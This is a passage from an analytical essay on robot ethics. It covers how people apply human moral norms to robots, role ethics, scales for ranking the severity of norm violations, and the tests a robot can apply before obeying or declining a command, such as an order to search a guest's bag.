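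Komatsu and colleagues found this agreement about norms after excluding participants who refused to treat the robot as something one can morally judge, for instance because it was "just a robot" or because its programmers were responsible. Of those who read about a robot in the chute experiment, they excluded 18.7% of the Japanese participants and 25.1% of the Americans. People find it easier to accept that a rule applies to a robot than that the robot is at fault for breaking it. Only 4.6% objected to judging the robot when explaining what was permissible, compared with 18.2% when explaining blame.

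### Smaller harms and other settings

Peter Kahn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and his colleagues studied how people respond when a robot commits an ordinary wrong in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012). Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that a hidden researcher controlled. After some small talk, each student had two minutes to find objects on a list, with a $20 prize for finding seven. Every student found at least seven, but Robovie said they had found only five and refused them the prize.

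The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which Robovie, a robot keeping score, miscounted. Most of the 40 students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a human but more than a vending machine. The students therefore treated the miscount as more than a malfunction, though 40 students and one robot are a small basis for a general claim. The experiment also measured accountability more than norms. A student could think that any scorekeeper, human or robot, must count honestly and still hold a robot less responsible for failing to.

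In other settings, people seem to judge robots by different standards. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research in which people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, although the circumstances and results were identical. Yet they allowed both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people about an accident in which the rescuer cannot save everyone. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of a robot that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that people simply want robots to save as many lives as possible.

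People may also see a different kind of wrong when the wrongdoer is artificial. *Perceptions of violations by artificial and human actors* rewrote 18 stories about human wrongdoing to feature artificial agents. Participants more often said that the artificial agent had done nothing wrong or a different kind of wrong. They were less likely to call its behaviour oppression or subversion. Both involve power and rank, which people may doubt that a machine has.

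The evidence supports starting with the human norm and checking for exceptions, especially where a robot would use force on someone or decide something on a person's behalf. It doesn't justify a blanket rule that people judge robots by human norms, or that they don't. For example, people rated most divisions of money as less appropriate when a language model chose them for someone, as the section on finding norms mentioned. None of these experiments involved a guest's bag, but nothing in them suggests that people would let a robot search one when they would forbid a nephew to.

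### Why judgements differ when they do

When people judge a human and a robot differently, they may be applying different norms. They may also be applying the same norm but think the two have different minds, or they may see the two as having different roles. These explanations have different consequences for designers.

If people apply a different norm to robots, their views on what a robot may do should differ from their views on what a human may do, even before they know what either did. The Japanese results fit this prediction. So does research by Kneer and Viehoff, cited by Chen and Xie, on dividing scarce resources. People said more often of an AI than of a human that it should put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit. Where the norms differ, designers need to survey people about robots, because surveys about human conduct will give the wrong answer.

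The explanation from minds starts with what people think a robot can understand and feel. Bigman and Gray report nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, in which people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they believed machines lack a complete mind. Beliefs about minds could also explain the gap in blame for inaction. Readers can easily imagine the repairman's horror at killing someone and excuse him for freezing, but it is harder to imagine what would make a robot hesitate, so they don't excuse the robot.

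Komatsu and colleagues asked participants how far robots can feel fear or pain, remember and deliberate. Japanese participants credited robots with more of these abilities than Americans did, but this did not predict how the two countries differed in their norms or in their willingness to judge robots at all. Beliefs about robots' minds probably matter, but they do not fully explain how people judge robots.

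The best evidence for the role explanation comes from a military dilemma. In *AI in the Sky*, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI must either launch a missile at a terrorist compound, risking a child's life, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Participants willing to judge the machines applied the same norms to all three. But according to the summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, they blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching. They blamed the machines similarly for either choice.

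People were lenient toward the repairman who did nothing in the mine, but they blamed the pilot heavily for holding back from the strike. A difference in role can explain both results, whereas a général tendency to excuse human reluctance cannot. The repairman comes upon an emergency by chance, while the pilot belongs to a chain of command that expects him to carry out strikes and can justify him when he does. *AI in the Sky* attributes the difference in blame to people's assumptions about how far each agent is embedded in social structures.

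If this is right, a human carer who searched the bag because her client told her to might get some sympathy as an employee following orders. People may not extend that excuse to the care robot, even if they think it was following the same rule.

Chen and Xie also found that judgments depend on how visible the programmers are. When participants were told that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the share who thought it should divert the train fell from 78.7% to 68.3%. When the question was what the engineers should program it to do, the share was 65.3%. Participants may have objected to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or to giving such decisions to a machine at all. Both objections also apply to less dramatic cases. A nephew who looks in one bag makes a single bad decision, but a company that programs its robots to search bags on request makes that decision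 for every hall they work in.

### From what people hold to what is right

Even if a survey showed that everyone in the man's town would judge the robot exactly as they would judge a nephew, the town's norm could be bad. The robot would still have to either follow it or break it.

It may sound odd to ask whether a robot has a reason to do anything. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes two ways of getting machines to act on our values. The first, which the paper considers infeasible, is to build artificial moral agents that would share our values and live by the moral standards that govern us. The second is to encode values in a machine that need not be moral itself. If the first is infeasible, "the robot has a reason to follow a norm" is shorthand for "the robot's designers have a reason to make it follow the norm."

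A moral relativist thinks that being right consists in having a community's approval, so what a community approves of cannot differ from what is right. This view respects differences between cultures and needs no mysterious moral facts beyond human practices. But it implies that a reformer who says her town is wrong to despise unmarried mothers is mistaken by definition until she has persuaded enough neighbours. The relativist can reply that she is appealing to something else the town believes in, such as fairness. That reply works when a town's norms conflict with its own ideals, but a reformer in a consistently cruel town would have no such ideals to appeal to.

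People who reject relativism can still agree that some norms create reasons. When everyone else drives on the right, a robot car should too, because driving on the left would be dangerous. Similarly, when a visitor trusts that nobody will open her bag, it would be unfair to take advantage of that trust. In both cases the norm matters because it protects safety or trust. If following a norm serves no such purpose, its popularity alone is a weak reason to follow it.

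### The objection from bad norms

Harmful norms, like honour killing, and privately unpopular ones, like staying at work until seven, can last a long time. A robot that followed whatever norms it detected would follow these too, and could help keep them going.

Imagine a community of 100 households with a custom of serving women last. Most families privately dislike it, and 25 have openly dropped it. Many others would drop it once they saw at least a quarter of their neighbours do so, a threshold that has just been reached. Then 15 of the 25 households that dropped the custom buy robots to serve the food, and the robots copy the majority. Visitors now see only ten households breaking the custom, so the families who were ready to change decide to wait. The next robot to arrive observes 90% compliance instead of 75% and infers that the norm is strong. The robots have made the custom more likely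 to last, even though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

Software can do in thousands of houses what a traditional butler could do in one, and there is some evidence that people take moral cues from robots. Jackson (2022) says in *Agency and Influence* that robots can have significant normative influence. His experiments showed that even a badly chosen question from a robot could weaken the moral norms that people applied. The thesis also covers a case where following the expected norm may do harm. A meek reply to sexist abuse of a female-presenting robot may reinforce the stereotype behind the abuse. Jackson and his colleagues tested replies that break this norm, looking for ones that would not damage the robot's credibility, and found a couple of promising styles.

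The objection shows that a robot's designers cannot excuse its conduct merely by pointing out that local people do the same, but it does not show that robots should ignore shared norms.

### Reasons to defer anyway

One reason to defer is predictability, which Malle saw as a benefit of norms among people. Even a robot with better moral judgement than its owner would be hard to live with if the owner could never tell what it would do. But predictability only helps people who can use it. A woman who knows that the robot will serve her last gains nothing from being able to predict its behaviour.

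Legitimacy also matters. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks who has the right to choose the principles that an AI acts on, and on what basis. Engineers at a robot company have no obvious right to decide how a family in another country should treat its guests. A norm that the family and its neighbours have worked out among themselves is more legitimate, provided that the people it burdens had some say in it. Customs that one group imposed on another fail this condition, and they include many of the worst norms.

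A further reason is that people disagree about morality and have no agreed way to settle their disagreements. In Chen and Xie's experiment, a third of participants said that diverting the train was impermissible. Of those 333 people, 89 also said that it should be done. A company that built one moral theory into its robots would take sides in such disputes. Following shared norms avoids this only where people share them, so it offers no guidance about the train, on which there is no consensus.

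Robots can also be wrong about which norms are bad. Suppose that 95 of a community's 100 norms are acceptable and five are harmful, and that a robot can tell which is which 90% of the time. If it disregards every norm it judges harmful, it will on average disregard 4.5 harmful norms and 9.5 acceptable ones, so more than two-thirds of the norms it disregards will be acceptable. This policy could still be worthwhile if following a harmful norm does more than about twice as much damage as breaking an acceptable one (9.5 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 2.1). That is easily true of a norm that gets people killed, but probably not of a custom about who pours the tea.

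This suggests that robots should follow shared norms by default, except when doing so would seriously harm someone, especially someone who never accepted the norm. A robot can also refuse to take part in a bad custom without campaigning against it. If the man's family wanted it to report which men his niece had been meeting, it could decline without joining their argument about honour.

### What a good assistant would do

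Confucian ethics offers another standard. On a role-based reading of this tradition, people are first of all sons, daughters, friends, teachers and officials, and living well means fulfilling these roles well. In the *Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, a duke asks about government, and Confucius answers that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. Each of these words names a role and also implies a standard for filling it, since a man can be a father without being a proper one.

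This approach would have a robot do what a good assistant, nurse or teammate would do in its place, rather than follow whatever rule the people around it hold. The tests that Briggs and Scheutz proposed already include whether a robot's role obliges it to do a task. A role ethicist would treat that test as the main one and use it to decide many of the others. The right action may also depend on the role. A good assistant would leave the bag shut and ask the man what was worrying him. A good nurse would probably do the same, but might speak to the visitor if she thought the bag contained sweets that could harm a diabetic patient. A good member of a rescue team would open an unconscious stranger's bag at once to look for medication.

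Roles can also supply duties that prohibitions leave out. An assistant who will not open the bag still has a client to look after. The visitor is a guest, and a robot that serves the host's household shares in its duties of hospitality towards her.

A good assistant does not simply obey. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, an early Confucian text, a disciple asks whether a son who follows his father's every command is a good son. Confucius sharply rejects the idea, saying that a father about to do wrong needs a son who will object, just as a ruler needs ministers who will. On this view, an assistant who objects to searching the bag serves the man well, because she is trying to keep him from wronging his guest. The tradition is less clear about what she should do if he ignores her. The *Analects* advises a son whose parents ignore his gentle objections to remain respectful, while the later philosopher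 Xunzi held that one should follow what is right rather than one's father or lord.

The objection from bad norms also applies to role ethics. Communities decide largely by convention what assistants and nurses are for, and some have had roles that nobody should fill well, such as the servant who informs on guests. The traditional Confucian roles were also mostly hierarchical, with wives below husbands and subjects below rulers. A defender can answer that being a good servant takes more than satisfying the job description, since a servant who spies may satisfy it and still betray the trust between host and guest. But the defender then needs a standard from outside the role to say which parts of it are worth keeping.

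People have known good and bad human nurses for generations, but nobody has comparable experience with robot nurses. Designers could model a robot nurse's role on the human one, but the experiments on forced medication suggest that the public would not accept all of it. People accepted a robot nurse's refusal of an order when the refusal protected a patient's autonomy, as they would from a human nurse, but they did not accept a robot overriding the patient. They seem to give a robot the nurse's duty to protect patients, but not all of the nurse's authority.

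## Ranking violations by severity

If the norm against opening a guest's bag does apply to the robot, breaking it could still be either minor, like coming in with muddy overshoes, or serious. The robot needs some idea of how serious the violation would be, because this affects whether the man's wish outweighs the norm and how firmly to word a refusal. Psychologists and criminologists have ranked violations in several ways, and their rankings do not always agree.

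### Grades of norm strength

Deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, has one operator each for prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions, so it treats all prohibitions as equally strong. Ordinary speech makes finer distinctions, with phrases from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle tested whether these phrases mark real degrees of strength. If they were loose synonyms, people asked to rank them would disagree on the order.

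In the first of Malle's four studies, 120 online participants ranked 23 terms, either for prescriptions or for prohibitions, from strongest to weakest. In the second, 393 people rated similar terms from 1 to 10. The average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the average rankings from the first study. Malle had split the terms into two lists with a few terms in common, to test whether the surrounding words affect how strong a term seems. The shared terms had almost the same averages in both lists.

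The third study asked 202 people to imagine joining a new community and learning its norms. They rated how strongly the community must feel about an act if someone calls it, for example, "required" or "forbidden". In the fourth study, 190 people ranked eight terms, then rated them from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"). Malle kept the terms that were clearly distinct by both methods, which left five grades of prescription and five of prohibition.

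| Prescription | Mean | Prohibition | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |

The paper gives "frowned upon" a mean of 4.25 and a 95% confidence interval of 3.94 to 5.08. The interval should be centred on the mean but isn't, so one of the three numbers is probably a misprint. Different people rated the two columns, so the equal scores for "called for" and "unacceptable" mean little. A robot could not infer from them that failing to do something called for is as bad as doing something unacceptable.

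Malle measured agreement by correlating each person's answers with the group average. The typical correlation was 0.60 for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions in the first study, and ranged from 0.74 to 0.83 in the fourth. When he analysed older data on how good or bad various acts are, he found correlations of 0.68 for good acts and 0.72 for bad ones.

He also reports higher figures after excluding people whose answers ran opposite to the group's. Some of them had probably read the scale backwards, but removing people who disagree is bound to raise agreement. In the third study, he excluded 15 of the 101 people who rated prescriptions, and the average correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.73. The exclusions made little difference in the fourth study, where he removed only 8 of 190 people.

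Malle does not know whether the terms keep their order for every type of act, so that an "unacceptable" harm is always worse than an "objectionable" one, or whether people use the terms consistently over time. He tested only English speakers. Above all, he does not know whether the scale is ordinal or interval. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the terms. On an interval scale, equal differences in score also mean equal differences in strength, so the step from "suggested" to "encouraged" would be about the same size as the step from "encouraged" to "called for".

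The type of scale matters when a robot adds the scores. Suppose it must either do one unacceptable thing or two things that people frown upon. Adding the mean scores gives 7.31 for the first option and 8.50 for the second, so the robot should choose the first. If only the order of the terms is meaningful, the squared scores are equally valid, but they add up to about 53 and 36, so the robot should choose the second. Even an interval scale would not settle the choice, because comparing sums with different numbers of terms also requires a true zero.

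The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed a way to measure intervals without asking people for numbers. In one version, people see two items at a time and say which is stronger. If 84% choose "barred" over "unacceptable", a standard statistical model puts the terms one unit apart. If 69% choose "unacceptable" over "objectionable", that gap is half a unit. The method needs some disagreement, because a unanimous choice shows which term is stronger but not by how much. In *Measuring Perceptions of Crime Severity*, Shao and Crano (2026) developed a Thurstone scale for crimes by having 227 people compare nine offences. Researchers could do the same with Malle's terms.

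### Four kinds of judgement

Malle expects people to judge a violation as worse when the norm it breaks is stronger. That is probably true on average, but a norm's strength cannot explain why one violation of it is worse than another. For example, reading the letters in a visitor's bag is worse than glancing into the bag when it is open, though both acts break the norm against looking into a visitor's bag.

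People also judge violations in more than one way. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the research, separates four kinds of judgement that psychologists had often treated as interchangeable.

| Judgement | What people judge | What they take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Badness | Anything, including accidents | The behaviour and its outcome |
| Permissibility | An intentional act, usually before it happens | The type of act |
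| Wrongness | An intentional act that has happened | The act and the agent's mental states |
| Blame | A person, for an act or an accident | Outcome, causation, intention, reasons, and whether the person could have prevented it |

Breaking one's own leg is bad but not morally wrong, while breaking someone else's leg on purpose is both. Badness also seems to depend on who the offender is. In a 2012 study by Linke, people judged a theft of $1,000 worth of clothing committed by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their ratings of how bad the theft was varied with how close they were to the thief, but their ratings of how wrong it was did not.

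Wrongness depends on the agent's reasons. It is normally wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. People seldom consider such reasons when judging whether an act is permissible, because they are usually judging a type of act before anyone has acted.

People consider more information when they assign blame than when they make other moral judgments. In several experiments that varied whether an agent meant harm and whether harm followed, people judged an accident less harshly than a failed attempt to cause harm, and a failed attempt less harshly than a successful one. Outcomes affect blame more than they affect judgments of wrongness or permissibility. Malle suggests this is because people use blame to regulate one another's behaviour and want to discourage carelessness as well as malice.

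In the review, Malle concludes that judgements of permissibility are mostly all-or-nothing, which seems to conflict with the scale of norm strength. In a large collection of American English, people used "bad" in phrases of degree, such as "how bad" or "pretty bad", 216 times as often as they used it as a simple category. For "permissible" and similar words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. Malle's conclusion is compatible with the scale if each word marks a different threshold on it. People rarely call an act "very forbidden", but they do choose between "forbidden" and "frowned upon".

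When the man gives his order, nothing has happened yet, so the robot is judging whether the act is permissible. Other people will judge afterwards, with more information, how wrong the act was and how much blame the robot deserves. To avoid serious violations, a robot therefore has to predict those later judgements as well as consult the norm.

### Acts that are both wrong and permissible

In the mine-train experiment, 49% of one group called it wrong for the repairman to switch the train, but only about 35% of another group denied that he was permitted to do so. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", these shares should be equal. Other studies have found hardly any difference between such terms. O'Hara and colleagues reported in 2010 that people gave very similar ratings whether the question used "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy".

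Malle suspects that the design of those studies hid the difference. Researchers asked whether an act that had already happened was permissible, which people may have heard as a question about whether it was wrong, and they used rating scales for judgements that people usually make as a yes or no. In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya instead think that researchers had chosen the wrong stories, and that judgements of permissibility and wrongness differ when someone uses a right selfishly.

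Their stories include a plane passenger who refuses to swap seats so that newlyweds can sit together, and a man who mows his lawn early on a Sunday although he knows it will probably wake the neighbours. Participants rated how wrong and how permissible each act was on separate 100-point sliders, and the researchers measured how far the averages lay from the overall mean, which was close to the midpoint. Among 318 people, the selfish acts averaged 8 points towards "wrong" and 13 towards "permissible". A later experiment with 237 people used harsher stories, including one about a landowner who will not share his well during a drought. These acts averaged 8 points towards "wrong" and 23 towards "permissible".

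People's views about rights and character help explain why their judgments of permissibility and wrongness differ. The more strongly participants believed that someone had a right to act as they did, the more permissible they considered the act. This belief did not predict how wrong they thought the act was. In another experiment with 256 people, judgments of wrongness, but not permissibility, were related to whether participants thought a good or a bad person would do such a thing.

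Murray and colleagues have good evidence that the two judgements can diverge, although the effect on wrongness was small, at eight points on a 100-point slider. The averages also do not show how many individuals gave both answers. In sacrificial dilemmas like the mine train, the researchers found no such divergence between badness and permissibility.

The distinction is useful for a robot whose owner has rights of his own. If the man tells it to mow the lawn at seven on Sunday morning, a robot that checked only whether this is permissible would start the mower without comment, while one that checked only whether it is wrong might refuse to let him use his own garden. Neither would be a good assistant. Searching the visitor's bag is different because the man has no right to do it, so he can't claim to be using his rights badly.

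### Surveys of how serious crimes are

Criminologists have been ranking violations the longest. In 1964, Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang published ratings of 141 offences, each described in some detail, and found strong agreement between social groups. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Severity of Crime* (1984) summarises a much larger US survey that Wolfgang directed in 1977. Its 60,000 participants were told that stealing a bicycle parked on the street scored 10 for seriousness. They were to give 20 to a crime that seemed twice as serious, and so on with no upper limit. Each person rated 25 of the 204 crimes.

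The scores ran from 72.1, for a bomb that kills 20 people in a public building, to 0.2, for a child under 16 who skips school. Because people judged ratios, an offense that scores 20 should be twice as serious as one that scores 10, a comparison that Malle's scale does not support.

Outcomes had a large effect on the scores. The bombing scored 43.9 when it killed one person and 24.5 when it injured nobody. The relationship between offender and victim also mattered. A parent who beat a young child to death scored 47.8, a husband who stabbed his wife to death 39.2, and a wife who stabbed her husband to death 27.9. Some violent crimes scored lower than other types of crime. Running a narcotics ring, for example, scored 33.8, more than some of the killings.

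Some scores are inconsistent. A bomb that slightly injured 20 people scored 30.5, while one that slightly injured a single person scored 33.0. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests that this happened because nobody rated all 204 crimes, so many people who rated one of these bombs never saw the other. A robot that relied on small differences between scores would sometimes rank the less severe crime as worse.

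The list also reflects the law of its time. Every act on it was illegal in at least one state in 1977, including consensual homosexual sex, which scored 1.3, more than twice the score for trespassing in someone's backyard (0.6). A robot that used these scores today would treat harmless private conduct as a minor crime. The list also leaves out acts that break a social norm but no law, such as reading a friend's diary.

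What people mean by "serious" is also unclear. Warr (1989), in *What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?*, surveyed Dallas residents and received 336 usable replies. Respondents distinguished how wrong a crime was from how much it harmed its victims, and judged its seriousness by whichever they rated higher. But a substantial minority saw no moral difference between crimes and ranked them by harm alone.

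People can give a crime the same seriousness score for different reasons. Visschers and Paoli (2025), in *A Comparison of Public and Police Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime*, surveyed 2,528 residents of Flanders and 396 police officers. The two groups had similar views of which crimes were serious, and both considered wrongness and harm, but they weighted them differently. *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness* (2025) adds that such surveys often fail to combine wrongness and harm systematically with the offender's intent. This is a serious gap if a robot needs to tell a mistaken request from a malicious one.

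### How far people agree

In the 1977 survey, men and women scored crimes similarly. Crime victims gave higher scores than non-victims, white participants gave higher scores than others, and older people took large thefts more seriously than younger people did. Averaging scores within groups can hide disagreement between individuals. In 1991, Rossi and colleagues correlated each person's ratings of crimes with the sample average, and the mean correlation was only 0.54, lower than Malle's figures for the words alone. People may agree that "forbidden" is stronger than "unacceptable" but disagree about which acts are forbidden.

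Legal scholars have argued about how far people agree on the severity of wrongs. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson and Kurzban had people rank 24 short scenarios and found very high agreement. They argue that people across demographic groups and cultures share intuitions about a core of wrongs, namely physical aggression, taking things without consent, and deception in transactions. In *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, Robinson specifies that people agree about how blameworthy offenders are relative to one another, but not necessarily about the sentence each should receive.

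Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), in *A Core of Agreement*, reply that judgements of wrongdoing vary significantly between cultural groups, even if the mental processes behind them are largely universal. They quote the other side's explanation that it got such high agreement by building the 24 scenarios only from principles it already knew to be nearly unanimous. This selection weakens the evidence about how much people agree in general, but it does less to weaken the claim that a core of agreement exists. A robot could be fairly confident that people will rank an unprovoked beating as worse than a petty theft, but much less confident about how they will rank two offences against privacy.

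For minor breaches, researchers can ask people which response would be fitting. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* used five violations, including singing in a library and reading a newspaper at the movies. Participants rated how appropriate it would be to do nothing, confront the offender, shun them or gossip about them. Researchers can ask this even about acts that no criminal code mentions. If people think someone who opens a guest's bag deserves a sharp word, but someone who takes money from it deserves to lose the friendship, the second act is more serious.

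Answers about sanctions also depend on what people think of the sanctions. Someone may consider an act disgraceful and still disapprove of gossip as a sanction, so judgments of immorality and willingness to sanction do not always rise together. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) compared 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China. Both measures were higher among Chinese participants than British ones, though. The Chinese participants saw people who behaved uncivilly as more immoral and were more willing to sanction them.

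Punishment has no common unit. Malle's review lists studies that measured it by prison terms, by "points of disapproval" in an economic game, and by how much hot chilli powder people mixed into someone's drink. Sanctions can help a robot rank violations, but because the units differ, they are a poor guide to how much worse one violation is than another.

### What a robot can know before it acts

Most of these rankings describe completed acts with known outcomes. When a robot receives an order, the outcome and how people will feel about it are still unknown, but the robot can estimate several things that affect severity.

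Developers can gauge a norm's strength in advance by asking people in the community which of Malle's terms fits an act. Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest that a robot could also estimate strength from how consistently people follow the norm, how urgently they warn one another about it, and how harshly they respond to a breach. As a first approximation, they assume that strength increases linearly with the share of people who comply and with other factors, such as the severity of a breach's consequences.

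If that is right, norm strength already includes the harm that breaches usually cause. A robot that added expected harm to norm strength would count the usual harm twice. It would do better to adjust for harm only in unusual cases, for instance when the visitor's bag contains insulin that will spoil if it gets warm.

Expected harm is the chance of each outcome multiplied by how bad that outcome would be. It might seem that crime scores could supply the second number, but they do this badly. In the 1977 survey, a shop owner who knowingly sold bad cooking oil scored 7.7. The score was 8.2 if a customer needed a doctor and 17.8 if the customer died. Suppose that one sale in a hundred kills someone, nine send someone to a doctor and the rest do no harm. The average score is then

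0.01 × 17.8 + 0.09 × 8.2 + 0.90 × 7.7 ≈ 7.8

which is almost the same as for a sale with no stated consequences. Most of the score reflects the owner's decision to sell oil that he knew was bad. This is encouraging in one respect, because the robot can judge the decision without knowing how it will turn out. But a robot that relied on such scores would treat a 1% chance of killing someone as a detail. It should estimate danger to people separately.

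Severity also depends on who would be harmed. If the man orders the robot to throw away his own medicine, he puts himself at risk, though he may not understand the danger. If he orders it to throw away the visitor's, she bears a risk she never accepted. The scores for fatal beatings and stabbings suggest that people judge violence especially severely when the victim is a child.

Some harms can be undone, which may make them less severe. In the 1977 survey, stealing an unlocked car and selling it scored 8.0, while stealing one and later abandoning it undamaged scored 4.4. The owner loses the car in both cases but can get it back in the second. Privacy violations are harder to reverse than they look. A robot can move a bag back to its chair, but it cannot make the man forget what he has learned about its contents. Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe a planning method that assigns a higher penalty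 to violations that last longer, so leaving the bag open all afternoon would receive a higher penalty than opening it for a moment.

Finally, the robot should consider what the requester knows. The man may think the bag is his own, and telling him whose it is may end the matter. If he knows that it belongs to his guest, the same request shows a worse intention. The robot's own knowledge also matters, because people blame an agent for an accident if it could have foreseen the outcome and should have prevented it. A robot that has calculated a risk and gone ahead therefore can't be excused on the grounds that it didn't know.

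### Four requests in two orders

On different days, the man tells the robot to push a visitor out of his doorway, to sign his sister's name on a cheque and cash it, to take a short cut through a neighbour's garden, and to mow the lawn early on Sunday. Suppose developers have asked his neighbours which of Malle's terms best describes each act. The neighbours' answers are invented, but the scores for the terms are Malle's. The crime scores are those of the closest items in the 1977 survey.

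| Request | Neighbours' term | Norm strength | Crime score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the visitor | forbidden | 10.58 (1st) | 1.5 (2nd) |
| Forge the cheque | barred | 9.47 (2nd) | 7.2 (1st) |
| Cross the garden | objectionable | 5.89 (3rd) | 0.6 (4th) |
| Mow on Sunday | frowned upon | 4.25 (4th) | 1.1 (3rd) |

Ranking by crime score instead of norm strength changes the order in two places. Pushing the visitor is the worst of the four by norm strength, because the norm against laying hands on a guest is very strong. It ranks well below forging the cheque by crime score, because the survey item describes a push after which nobody needs medical treatment. Crossing the garden ranks above mowing the lawn by norm strength, because the neighbours object more to a trespasser on their land, but below it by crime score, because the survey item concerns loud behaviour that disturbs the whole neighbourhood.

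The push's crime score of 1.5 applies only if the push does not put the victim in hospital, and the robot does not know whether it will. An intentional injury that puts the victim in hospital scored 11.9. If *p* is the chance that the push does this, its average score is 1.5 + 10.4*p*, which exceeds the 7.2 for forgery only when *p* is above about 55%. Few people would accept a 50% chance of putting an elderly guest in hospital to avoid forging a cheque. Ranking by norm strength is safer here because it does not depend on the push causing no serious injury.

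Norm strength can mislead in other cases. If the sister is in hospital and has asked her brother to sign for her, he is no longer asking for what the neighbours call forgery. If the short cut runs over a bed of seedlings, the neighbour could lose a summer's work, and asking people about crossing gardens in general would not reveal this.

The 1977 survey has no score for looking into a guest's bag, but the neighbours could still choose a term for how serious it is. If they chose "unacceptable", the search would rank as less severe than the forged cheque but more severe than the short cut. The robot would then have to adjust that ranking for what this bag might contain and for the man's inability to unlearn its contents.

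## Recognising that a command breaks a norm

Even if the man's neighbours all agree that searching a guest's bag is unacceptable, the norm protects the guest only if the robot recognises that an order would lead it to search the bag. "Look in her bag" states the forbidden act, but "Bring me my glasses" could lead to the same search without mentioning it, if the robot infers that the glasses might be in the bag.

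### The five tests

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a robot that applies a simple version of the five tests for orders listed in the introduction. Each test needs different information.

| Test | What the robot needs to know | An order that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it has a plan for achieving the goal | "Tune the piano", to a robot that never learned how |
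| Capacity | What its body can do, now and normally | "Carry this upstairs", when its arm is broken |
| Priority and timing | Its other goals and how urgent they are | "Dust the shelves", while it is helping the man up from a fall |
| Social role | Who is speaking and what it owes that person | "Follow me", from a stranger in the street |
| Normative permissibility | Which norms apply, and what the task would involve and cause | "Look in her bag" |

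A robot need not always refuse a command that fails a test. If it does not know how to carry out the command, it should also consider whether it could learn, from whom, and how long that would take. A command can fail the role test even when the right person gives it. Briggs and colleagues imagine a care-home resident who asks a robot to come and help in her room when its job is to stay available in the common area.

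Briggs and Scheutz's program combines the role and norm tests in one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to achieve that goal and no norm permits it not to. A supervisor's wishes create obligations, except for goals that only an administrator may set. In the man's house, he might be the supervisor and the care company the administrator. The program has only one norm, which permits anyone to refrain from an action that could harm an agent.

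In standard deontic logic, the second half of this rule would be redundant, because being obliged to do something means the same as not being permitted to leave it undone. The rule works here because the obligation comes from the robot's role and the permission comes from a norm, so they can conflict.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the program on a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a desk. When a person told it to walk forward, it had no information that this was unsafe, so it accepted the goal. Its walking script switched on the sonar only after it accepted the goal, and the sonar detected no surface ahead. The robot stopped and explained that there was no support. When the person repeated the order, the robot refused because it now had information that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot treated the promise as an exception to the rule, and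 walked forward when told to again.

The robot had the same norm throughout, but at first it lacked the fact that made the norm relevant. It also accepted the promise without checking it. A robot that did the same in the hall would open the bag as soon as the man claimed his visitor had asked for her glasses, even if she hadn't.

Briggs and Scheutz list the norm test last without explaining why. One good reason is that a robot that cannot carry out an order will not break a norm by obeying it, so running the easier tests first can save work. Another is that the norm test needs a plan to examine. Their program, however, uses a slightly different order. It first checks that it has a plan, then checks role and norms, and only afterwards detects whether the action fails. This is safer than testing every ability first, because trying an action can itself break the norm. For example, a robot that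 tugs at the clasp to see whether its gripper can open the bag has already begun the search.

The order of the tests also affects what the robot can tell the man. If it stops at the capacity test and says it cannot work the clasp, he may offer to hold the bag open. The robot therefore needs the result of the norm test before it explains a refusal, even if another test has already ruled out the task.

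### The act, the plan and the effects

A command can break a norm through the act it names, a step the robot would take to carry it out, or an effect of carrying it out. "Look in her bag" breaks a norm through the act it names. The robot can detect this before making any plan, provided it knows whose bag the speaker means.

Briggs and colleagues give an example in which the command is proper but the robot's plan for carrying it out breaks a norm. A contractor asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence because it does not understand that it may not take just any plank within reach. Briggs and colleagues suggest that if the contractor had asked for a plank from the fence next door, the robot could have taken this as implicit consent. That seems too generous, because the fence is not the contractor's. His request would be some evidence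 that the neighbour had agreed, but it could not replace the neighbour's agreement.

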